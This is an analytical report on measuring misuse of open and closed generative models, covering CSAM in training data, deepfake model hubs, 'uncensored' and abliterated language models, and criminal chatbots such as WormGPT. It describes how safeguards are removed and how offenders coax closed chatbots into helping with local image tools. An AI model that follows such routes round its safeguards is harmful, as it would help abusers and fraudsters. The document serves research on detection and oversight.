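IWF analysts also find the models that people use to make such images. In December 2025 they found 202 models on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or child sports celebrities, while others were made to depict particular sexual acts or the anatomy of a particular age group.

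This is better evidence than a keyword search on a model hub, because a model of a known abuse victim on an abuse forum leaves little doubt about its purpose. But 202 is a count of files on one site, and does not show how many people downloaded the models or how many images they made with them. One person can also be responsible for many files. The IWF attributes the collection of models depicting 128 victims to a single offender, who its analysts believe is still active.

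Threads about developing such models have drawn tens of thousands of views, though one person may account for several views. The charity expects the true number of models to be much higher than it can detect through monitoring, because users also keep them offline and exchange them over encrypted networks. Future counts may also become less informative because some newer image models can imitate a particular child without an add-on file. A fall in the number of shared models would therefore not necessarily mean that fewer people were making abuse imagery.

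### Do offenders prefer local models?

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate AI CSAM, and it uses "open-source" broadly enough to include open-weight models. Part of its evidence comes from forums where analysts have seen members advise each other against cloud-based tools such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Some forums ban anyone who tries to make abuse imagery with such tools. Members say they fear surveillance, data retention, and being traced.

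These statements are worth taking seriously because the members are warning each other about arrest and have little to gain by lying about which tools they consider safe. Their fear is also realistic, because closed providers keep records.

The files that forum members share also suggest that they use open-weight models. A fine-tuned model or a LoRA file is useful only to someone with access to the base model's weights, so the 202 models would have little value on a forum whose members relied on closed services. In 2025, the analysts saw newly released open video models become popular with offenders immediately, but this is weaker evidence because the IWF has not published a count of videos by model.

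Not everyone follows the forums' advice. In January 2026, a member of one forum shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine. Analysts placed three in Category C and considered eight others exploitative but not criminal. They could not verify that Grok had produced any of the images. The bans suggest that some members had tried cloud tools, or at least that moderators expected them to.

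The preference is also for running a model on one's own machine, which is slightly different from a preference for open weights, because a rented server running an open-weight model would raise many of the same fears. In practice, though, anyone who insists on working offline needs a model with downloadable weights.

A larger problem is that the evidence comes from dark web forums, whose members already take steps to stay anonymous. It supports the claim that these communities prefer local models, and much of the AI imagery they exchange probably comes from open-weight models. Less careful or less skilled people may behave differently, and they would rarely appear in forum discussions. Forum users also make some use of closed systems. Analysts found them discussing how to get closed chatbots to help them set up local image tools.

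On the open web, the IWF has found companion sites that offer sexual conversations with simulated children and generate criminal images. Members of the public reached some through advertisements on mainstream social media. Visitors do not need their own model, and the operator may be running an open-weight model or paying for access to a closed one. Over two months in 2025, analysts acted on 17 reports of AI CSAM from one chatbot site. They could not test whether its chatbots had generated the images because that was outside the IWF's legal remit.

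## Auditing image and video models: training sets and model hubs

Outsiders can audit an image generator without running it. If the developer trained it on public data, outsiders can search those data for illegal material. They can also count the altered versions that people have uploaded to a model hub. Neither audit shows a person misusing a model, but both avoid the legal risk of prompting one for illegal images.

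### How David Thiel searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and released it for AI research in 2022. Parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image generators. Anyone who trains a model on the list has to download the pictures from the original websites. LAION also used software to score how likely each picture was to be "unsafe", meaning sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

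People who worked with LAION's list of links had suspected for some time that a few led to child sexual abuse material. According to the AI Incident Database, a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee that it had caught them all. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) made the first count of them, using several kinds of automated search and checks by outside analysts.

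David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. An outside party had told the observatory that the list seemed to include abuse imagery and that nobody would act on the complaint. Thiel checked that party's sample with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash matching service, and found no matches. He then began a more methodical search of the list in September 2023.

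Thiel sent PhotoDNA only a web address, and the service fetched and checked the picture, so he never had to download or view the file. By default, PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years.

He therefore started with the links that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be unsafe. When PhotoDNA found a match, he sent the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts are allowed to view such images. They removed false matches and noted cases where they could not tell the person's age.

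Thiel then used the confirmed images to find others. Image software can represent each picture as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar subjects. A nearest-neighbour search takes one picture's numbers and returns the pictures whose numbers are closest. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, which were copies of 43 different images.

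Thiel looked for previously unreported abuse images by running unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sending the highest-scoring links to the Canadian analysts. He also compared cryptographic hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This doesn't require downloading the images, so it can identify exact copies of known images that have since gone offline.

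Together these methods found 3,226 suspected instances of abuse imagery, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The other 2,218 may also have been abuse imagery. The Canadian charity confirmed matches "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

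### How many images the search missed

About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead. If abuse images were as common behind the dead links as behind the live ones, the true number would be about 43% higher than his count (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Thiel expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures, which would make the true number higher still. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times what he had found.

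LAION later ran its own search and argued that the problem was smaller than some had claimed. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes of known images and web addresses from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian charity, and with more hashes from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. The matches it lists for each supplier add up to 2,861, so the suppliers' lists must overlap.

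LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" because many of the links are probably dead. The bound holds only for unaltered copies of images that LAION's partners already knew about, so the dataset may have linked to more abuse images than LAION could match. Still, the two searches produced counts of roughly the same scale, and even 2,236 links would be fewer than one in two million of the links in the dataset.

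### What happened to the dataset and to Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its takedown notice, LAION (2023) said it had filtered the links for illegal content before releasing them. Thiel objected that the filter relied partly on keywords such as "underaged", which people who post abuse imagery tend to avoid. He believed a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION remove every image already known to the hotlines. He told Fortune (2023) that he blamed a competitive field in which companies had "effectively rushed to market" many of their projects.

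Anyone who compared a corrected list with the old one could see which links had been removed and use them to find the illegal images. LAION therefore removed many harmless links as well. It dropped about 65 million entries from one version of the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, and about 176 million from a stricter version that also excludes most sexual content. People who still have the old list can delete every link missing from the new one without learning which ones led to illegal images.

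Thiel was more concerned about the models that people had already trained. He singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5, which, according to IEEE Spectrum, Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In his report, he recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on it, where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no host that had stopped distributing them.

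Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, so it is unclear whether Thiel's findings played any part. The model remained available on the site after the removal, and Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted over three million monthly downloads of it there in *Deepfakes on Demand*.

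### What abuse images in training data prove

Thiel's audit shows that a public dataset linked to illegal images, and that people who downloaded all the pictures probably possess some. It does not establish that a particular model was trained on a particular image, because developers often use only part of a dataset and dead links yield no picture. The inference is fairly strong for the early Stable Diffusion models, whose developers, according to Thiel, used a broad cross-section of the data, including pictures with high unsafe scores.

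It is harder to know how much those images contributed to a model's ability to produce new abuse imagery. A model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel's report says the abuse images may not have "drastically" changed what the models can do beyond this, but probably had some influence. Repeated copies are a particular worry because a model is more likely to imitate a picture that appears many times in its training data, and the victims could then reappear in its output.

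Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the abuse images and one without, and ask both for illegal pictures to measure the effect properly. Hardly anyone could do this lawfully. A clean training set also wouldn't show that a model is safe, because the model might still produce illegal pictures by combining elements of lawful ones, and users can fine-tune it on whatever they like.

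Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data it had filtered to remove adult sexual content. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models tagged as sexual that were derived from the 1.x versions, but only 186 derived from the 2.x versions. They found 19,015 derived from SDXL, a later release whose technical report does not discuss filtering.

The drop from 37,075 sexual models to 186 exaggerates the change in what people used the model for, because they made far fewer derivatives of any kind from the 2.x versions. There were 0.49 sexual models for every non-sexual one among the 1.x derivatives and 0.20 among the 2.x derivatives. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models based on 1.x and 900 based on 2.x. Some Reddit users wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not produce sexual images, so the filtering may explain part of its unpopularity. Kamachee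 and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design may also have contributed.

Audits like Thiel's are possible only when the training data are public. He suspected that other generators had similar problems, but their developers had published nothing he could search. The LAION finding therefore can't show that Stable Diffusion's training data were worse than a competitor's undisclosed data.

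Abuse images can also turn up in training data for software that does not generate pictures. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The charity used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected were abuse imagery or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed known or identified victims. The collection had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. The images were no longer available there after the charity sent a removal notice.

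Roughly one image in a thousand in NudeNet was of this kind, a far higher share than anyone has found in LAION-5B. The comparison is loose because the Canadian charity also counted harmful material that may not legally be abuse imagery. The finding does not show whether a model can generate abuse imagery, since a detector only classifies the pictures it receives. It matters to the victims, and it shows how far such files can spread through respectable research. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of 50 projects sampled, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had used the classifier or model.

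### Counting deepfake models

Model hubs show outsiders more directly what people do with a model after its release. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute used only the names, tags, descriptions and download counts that the hubs publish to study models that imitate identifiable people. They generated no images, because they considered using the models unethical.

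Hawkins and colleagues began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". Using the site's API, they collected every model with this tag and found 34,439, downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. Four-fifths also had the tag "LoRA". Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator, and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024.

The models came from 2,804 accounts, but a small group of users uploaded many of them. One account had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Uploaders earned little from tips on the site, about $1,500 for all the models combined. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

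The "Celebrity" tag is a reasonable sign that a model depicts a real person, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model is for sexual images. About 14.5% of the models also had the tag "sexy", and only 77 had the tag "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had reason to avoid such words. Some hinted at the purpose in other ways, such as one who wrote that a model of an adult performer was mostly biased towards sexual images because of its training data.

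Hawkins and colleagues also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, to see which base models people were altering. They dropped rarely downloaded models and, on Civitai, kept only LoRA files. This left 15,349 models, which they labelled by hand from the names and descriptions.

| Derivatives of | Models labelled | Imitate a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
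| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Only 257 of the 2,081, or 12%, also met the researchers' test for sexual content, mainly because they depicted adult performers. People probably use more of the models than that for sexual images, since any of the others might also produce such images and the test depended on what uploaders chose to disclose. But counting all 34,439 "Celebrity" models as tools for sexual abuse would be an overcount.

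The download total does not show how many images people made, and the model count leaves out privately shared models. Hawkins and colleagues found no evidence that anyone depicted had consented, but they could not check with the people themselves.

The hubs keep records that outsiders can't reconstruct. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse imagery and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. This is consistent with effective screening, but a search of public pages would miss models with misleading descriptions.

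### Bounties and relocated models

Journalists were reporting on Civitai before the Oxford study. In 2023, 404 Media described a feature that let users offer a "bounty", a reward in the site's own currency, to anyone who would make a model for them. Some users requested models of real people. These requests are better evidence of intent than a finished model's tags, because the user has to state what they want.

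Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer examined the bounties more systematically in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). They collected public requests over 14 months and found that adult content had grown to a majority of them. Fewer users asked for explicit deepfakes, mostly of famous women, even though the site's rules prohibited such deepfakes. The study measured demand, and unfulfilled requests may have produced no images.

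Models can also move to another site after an audit. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after the Oxford team had collected its data. Users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Kamachee and colleagues. The Oxford team had found fewer than 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face in its filtered sample. A new search of Civitai alone would have shown a sharp fall and missed the models that had moved to Hugging Face.

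### Comparing video models

Kamachee and colleagues studied which open-weight video generators people preferred for sexual content. They selected the ten general-purpose model families released since 2024 that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then explored over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most did not let them count results by model. They settled on Civitai, an archive of deleted Civitai models, and six subreddits (Reddit discussion boards), three for sexual AI content and three for ordinary AI art.

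For each group of subreddits, they divided each model's search hits by the total for all ten models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the hits on the sexual subreddits and 15.79% on the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54.

A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in sexual communities than in ordinary ones, relative to the other models. Wan's figures do not mean that people made 40% of sexual AI videos with it, or that most Wan users make sexual videos. Stable Video Diffusion had a larger share of the sexual hits, at 45.51%, but a lower ratio (1.90) because it was also popular on the ordinary subreddits.

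The ratio also depends on which models are in the comparison. It can be written as

(n ÷ N) ÷ (s ÷ S) = (n ÷ s) × (S ÷ N),

where n and s are one model's hits in sexual and ordinary communities, and N and S are the totals for all models. Adding another model to the list changes S ÷ N, and therefore moves every ratio up or down by the same factor. In a separate comparison with Grok Imagine, a closed system, the ratio for Wan was 1.39 and that for Stable Video Diffusion was 1.04. Both are about 55% of the earlier values, as one would expect if the totals had changed. The order of the models is therefore more informative than whether a particular one is above or below 1.

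Even the order varies between sites:

| Model | Reddit hits | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan, which is above 1 on every measure, but each of the other three falls below 1 on at least one. Wan's ratio for videos is 1.04, but it had 90.62% of the ordinary videos, so even a 100% share of the sexual ones would have raised the ratio only to 1.10.

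### Why these are only proxies

A search hit shows only that a model's name appears in a post or on a page. The post may be a complaint or a question from someone who has never run the model. Some names are also everyday words. The researchers searched for "Cosmos" and "mochi", which on a general art board could return pictures of space or rice cakes. Those results would inflate the two models' ordinary counts and make their ratios too low.

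Adult content is an even less direct measure of abuse, since much of it is lawful. Kamachee and colleagues counted it because searching for non-consensual imagery would have raised ethical and legal problems, and because people tend to make and share such imagery out of public view. Some adult content is in a cartoon style, although they did not see sexual cartoons as the main use of any of the ten models. Their assumption that adult content and non-consensual imagery go together is reasonable for a model that produces realistic bodies. It is weaker if models differ in how well they preserve the face in a victim's photograph, since this matters a great deal for non-consensual imagery and very little for invented characters.

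The models in the Oxford study depict real people, but most have no clear sexual purpose. The video study tracks sexual content but does not establish whether it depicts real people. Non-consensual intimate imagery involves both a real person and sexual content, and neither study measures how often the two occur together. The only direct overlap is a group of 257 models in the Oxford sample, which mostly depict adult performers.

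The proxy can be a poor measure of harm, as the case of Grok shows. In November 2025, Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the discussion on the sexual subreddits and had a ratio of 0.58, well below the figures for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion. The wave of abuse that began in late December came through Grok's image-editing feature, which the searches for video generators did not cover.

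## Finding uncensored language models on model hubs

Outsiders who audit image generators mostly avoid running them, because a test might produce an illegal picture. Language models carry less of this risk, so a researcher can usually download one and see what it refuses. But there are far too many models to test them all.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) put the number of language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 at 700,000, each taking at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all on one computer would take more than 13 years, not counting the time needed to prompt them. A hundred computers could install them in about seven weeks, which is too expensive for a university team but perhaps not for a large company.

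Each model has a page on the hub, and reading it is quicker than running the model. The uploader can use the page to describe the model, name its base model and list its training data, but many uploaders leave out some or all of this. A search for "uncensored" also misses any model whose page doesn't use that word.

### Tracing where models came from

Lin and colleagues worked around the gaps by tracing which models were built from which. One model's page did not mention safeguards, but it listed an uncensored base model and a fine-tuning dataset known to contain harmful text, so they inferred that the model was probably uncensored too. When they later tested it, it answered about 93% of harmful prompts.

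To do this on a large scale, they built a graph whose points were 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face, as of July 2025. Arrows ran from each model or dataset to anything made from it, for example by fine-tuning a model, merging two models or compressing one to fit a smaller computer.

They then labelled a small part of the graph. Their 1,218 uncensored models came from an online directory and from models whose pages carried an "uncensored" tag. They used another 1,218 models, mostly from companies and non-profits that described their safety training, as censored examples. They also labelled 89 uncensored datasets and 82 censored ones. Some of the uncensored datasets contained harmful text, while others were ordinary collections with every refusal removed.

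A graph attention network, a kind of machine-learning software, spread these labels to the rest. Each point *v* starts with a list of numbers, h(v), that encodes the text of its page, its stated origins and whether it is a model or a dataset. The software computes a new list from those of its neighbours:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u), summed over every neighbour *u* of *v*.

W is a grid of numbers learned during training, and α(v,u) is neighbour *u*'s weight, which lets more informative neighbours count for more. A last step turns h′(v) into a probability for each label and picks the more probable one. The software identified 11,598 uncensored models this way.

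Lin and colleagues checked the method by hiding a fifth of the labelled examples at a time and training the software on the others. It labelled 98.85% of the hidden models correctly. Simple keyword matching was right for about 74%, and a language model that read each page separately was right for about 85%.

The hidden examples were easier to classify than the models the method was meant for, because each had a page clear enough for a person to label. The censored examples also came from organisations, while many uncensored models come from hobbyists, so the software may partly have learned to tell organisations' pages from hobbyists' pages. It also made some mistakes that a reader would not, such as classing Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored, apparently because the model's page warns that its output can be unpredictable.

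The software also did not search all 700,000 models. About 92% of the 17,104 models turned up in searches for words such as "uncensored" or "NSFW" (not safe for work), and a modified model with an innocent name and description would usually not have entered the graph. The method rejected 5,506 of the 17,104 models, and it did more to discard false hits than to find models that a search would miss.

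### What the sample of 84 shows

Lin and colleagues ran 84 of the models that the software had labelled uncensored and confirmed that all 84 were. If 3.5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 84 would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the sample was random, the false-positive rate is probably below about 3.5%, or roughly 400 of the 11,598 models.

The sample was not quite random, however, because the researchers drew 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the base models of those 48. Compressed copies make up three-quarters of the full list but only a quarter of the 48. Finding no errors in 12 compressed copies would, on its own, be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. The true rate is probably much lower, because compression seems to change a model's behaviour very little. In the test, compressed copies answered 68% of harmful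 prompts, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

The test doesn't measure how many uncensored models the software missed. To estimate that, the researchers would have had to run a random sample of the 5,506 models it rejected, and another of the hundreds of thousands that never entered the graph. They ran 22 censored models, but included them because someone had made uncensored versions of them. Lin and colleagues call their total a lower bound, since uploaders can hide or misstate what a model is.

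"Confirmed" also needs some care, because the paper gives no threshold for calling a single model uncensored. The researchers sent each model 55 harmful prompts, five in each of 11 categories, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts on average and the censored ones 23%. That gap is large, but the 69% average means that many "uncensored" models still refused quite often. Two other language models rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged just over 4.

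### An ordinary model with 19 million downloads

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore generate harmful content. By this definition, the most popular uncensored model on Hugging Face is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. The French company Mistral AI released this general-purpose model without moderation for others to build on, so it counts as uncensored even though nobody removed any safeguards from it.

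There is a case for including such models, because a criminal who wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse can start from one. GPT-J-6B, an early model from the research group EleutherAI that is also on the list, reportedly powered criminal chatbots. But a reader who hears of 11,598 uncensored models, some with millions of downloads, will probably think people are downloading deliberately altered models in those numbers.

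The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million of these, nearly half, and most of the ten are general-purpose models like Mistral's. About 92% of the models on the list had 10,000 or fewer downloads.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a keyword search aimed at altered models and got a much smaller total. He found 8,608 repositories (folders that each hold a model's files) with 43.1 million recorded downloads combined. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, an ordinary model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million.

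Even for deliberately altered models, download counts don't measure how many people use them, let alone how much misuse occurs. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model, and someone who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same file every day. Sokhansanj could not get download figures for 837 of his repositories.

### From models to services

Lin and colleagues next looked for people who had used these models, which is better evidence than a file on a hub. They collected 853 web apps that advertised uncensored services in seven online directories, and kept the 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They then tried to identify the backend models from the apps' settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic.

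The paper's introduction gives 543 backend models, of which 173 were uncensored and derived from 98 open-source models. A more detailed account later in the paper gives 636 backend models in 65 apps, of which 374 were open-source. Removing duplicates left 173 distinct open-source models, 98 of them uncensored. The later account is probably right, because the paper's percentages for licence violations also use 98 as the total. Both accounts give 52 as the number of apps that ran on at least one uncensored model.

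The researchers found fewer than one in a hundred of the 11,598 models running behind a web app. The share in actual use must be higher, since they identified no backend for 123 of the 188 apps and could not see private use. Still, the result suggests that a few models account for much of the use, as one model served 18 of the 52 apps.

Not all of the 52 apps are criminal services either. Erotic role-play was the most common use, offered by 37 apps, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious services, although much of it is lawful between adults. More seriously, 29 of the 37 role-play apps included characters that users could steer into child sexual abuse scenarios. Most of the 52 apps also let users choose a censored or closed model, so a particular answer may not have come from an uncensored one.

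One role-play app had renamed its two uncensored backend models, which hid their origin from customers. Its discussion server had over 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues searched the server for people who mentioned paying and found 183, a lower bound on the number of subscribers. A quarter of the uncensored models behind the 52 apps had licences that prohibited commercial use, so some of the models' developers could object on those grounds if they knew about the apps.

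On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the researchers found 229 apps that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and only 14 malicious. They also searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and the other 12 explained how to build a private alternative to a paid criminal chatbot. The team had earlier studied such chatbots as commercial services.

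The forum figures are small, but they probably understate the interest because the researchers searched for models by name. A seller who wants customers to believe a product is original has good reason not to name the model it uses.

### The counts since 2025

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a more recent attempt at a full count. The company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to classify the results. About 30% of the 17,727 hits were false positives. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

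These proportions are close to those of Lin and colleagues, who attributed 8,647 of their 11,598 models to compression. Each list therefore has only about 3,000 to 4,000 models that aren't compressed copies of others. The copies still matter because they are the versions most people can run at home, and because they remain available if the hub removes the original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies in the 10a Labs count. One of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other people's copies of the same models remained. Lin and colleagues also found a third of their models on at least one of five other hubs.

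Others have counted models by their labels. In May 2026, an NPR report carried by WXXI News put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated" or with one of two similar tags.

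| Source | Period covered | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models labelled from their pages and origins | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that matched a list of search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Search results after a language model had sorted them | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
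| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | over 6,500 |

The two latest figures are lower than those from 2025, but they don't show that the number of models fell. Searching by tag finds only models that uploaders chose to tag, while the larger counts also used names and descriptions. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also matches many unaltered models, and Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards.

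A trend within one count is safer to rely on. 10a Labs found that new original models rose from about 89 a month before November 2025, when a tool that automates abliteration became available, to about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Its developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded more than 13 million times, according to *FT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. The 10a Labs figures imply that people had made only about 800 originals with the tool by early March, so the developer may also be counting copies, or production may have risen sharply in the spring.

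A rise in the number of uncensored models does not necessarily mean that they are used more. 10a Labs also counted apps on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and found that the number of new apps rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. The company links this growth to an online library from which programmers can install a model with one command. It seems reasonable that easy installation would matter more to programmers than having another thousand models to choose from.

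It classed 411 of the 1,643 apps (25%) as explicitly malicious, compared with 14 of 229 (6%) in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues. The apps may have become worse in the meantime, but the two teams also used different tests. All 14 of the earlier malicious apps were for role-play or storytelling. Most were sexual, and one imitated Hitler. 10a Labs included hacking, fraud and malware, and no human checked its classifications. Neither figure shows that anyone used the apps to commit a crime.

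### Labels and behaviour

Nearly all these counts rely on how uploaders describe their models. Sokhansanj tested how well these descriptions predict behaviour by sending unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 74.1% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 18.8%, so the descriptions are informative.

The two groups overlapped, though. One altered model complied with only 35% of the prompts, while the unaltered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 41%. A researcher who counted models as uncensored only if they complied with at least half the prompts would miss two of the 20 altered models. Lowering the threshold to 40% would miss only one, but would also include the DeepSeek model.

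The result would also depend on the prompts. Some of Sokhansanj's prompts were about material that Chinese rules restrict, and a model trained elsewhere might not refuse them. He chose recent, large models from different families instead of a random sample, so his averages can't be used to correct the larger counts.

Counting models by behaviour rather than by label would add ordinary models with weak safeguards and remove altered ones that still refuse. The count would better reflect what a malicious user cares about. But it would not reveal a model's purpose any better than a label does, because a security researcher and a criminal may want the same answers. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to produce malicious code or break into systems, and Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes.

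Labels can also change when a hub enforces its rules. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3 whose name didn't advertise that use. If other uploaders start choosing less explicit names, a search by label will find fewer models even if just as many are available.

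## Investigating criminal chatbots

Sellers of criminal chatbots are open about their purpose, whereas a hub rarely shows what people use an uncensored model for. The sellers advertise on hacking forums and on the messaging app Telegram, and promise help with malicious software or with phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. An investigator who finds such an advertisement tries to get access to the chatbot, test whether it does what the seller claims, and identify the backend model. Sellers have reasons to obstruct each of these steps, and investigators who complete all of them often find that the backend model is closed.

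### WormGPT

The best-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023. Access generally cost €60 to €100 a month and a private installation about €5,000, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the network security company Cato Networks. In July, the email security company SlashNext brought the service to wider attention by reporting that WormGPT had written a persuasive email of the kind fraudsters use to get a company's staff to pay fake invoices.

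On 8 August, the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs publicly identified the man selling WormGPT under an alias. Its makers closed it the same day and blamed the media attention.

WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model from EleutherAI. This is plausible because GPT-J had no safeguards to remove, but there is little public evidence for it. Simonovich states the connection as fact without explaining how anyone established it, and the academics best placed to test it never got a working copy of WormGPT.

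### Finding and buying the chatbots

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Indiana University Bloomington carried out the first systematic study of criminal chatbots, *Malla*. They searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. This left 25 advertisements for 14 services.

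The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. Their university's ethics board had approved the purchases, and they always asked for a free copy first. One seller grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. Three other services, including WormGPT, took payment in cryptocurrency but never provided access. Forum users had also complained of scams involving four of the services.

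The researchers traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The addresses received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total according to the study. This seems too high, because the study gives the amounts as about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, which were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at the time. The last payments came five weeks after WormGPT had reportedly closed, so either its makers kept taking money or somebody else was using its name to collect payments. The payments are evidence of demand, but they don't show that buyers received a working chatbot.

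The study's total of 212 malicious services combines the 14 advertised services with 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on a choice of models. Lin and colleagues found 749 candidates there through keyword searches, and software picked out 571 with suspicious descriptions. The researchers sent these chatbots requests taken from the criminal services' advertisements, making each request three times. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable, such as code that compiled into a program. An ordinary chatbot might sometimes pass this test too, so the total depends partly on how well the software judged the descriptions.

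### What the chatbots produced

Lin and colleagues sent each of the nine services 31 requests, three times each. They used automated checks to test whether code compiled, whether emails were readable, and whether common detection tools flagged the results. Depending on the service, 5% to 67% of answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled. Two security professionals reviewed 30 code samples from the services and the public chatbots, all of which had compiled and escaped detection, and found that 26 were malicious. Price did not reliably indicate quality, as a $10 service did better than one that cost $120 a month.

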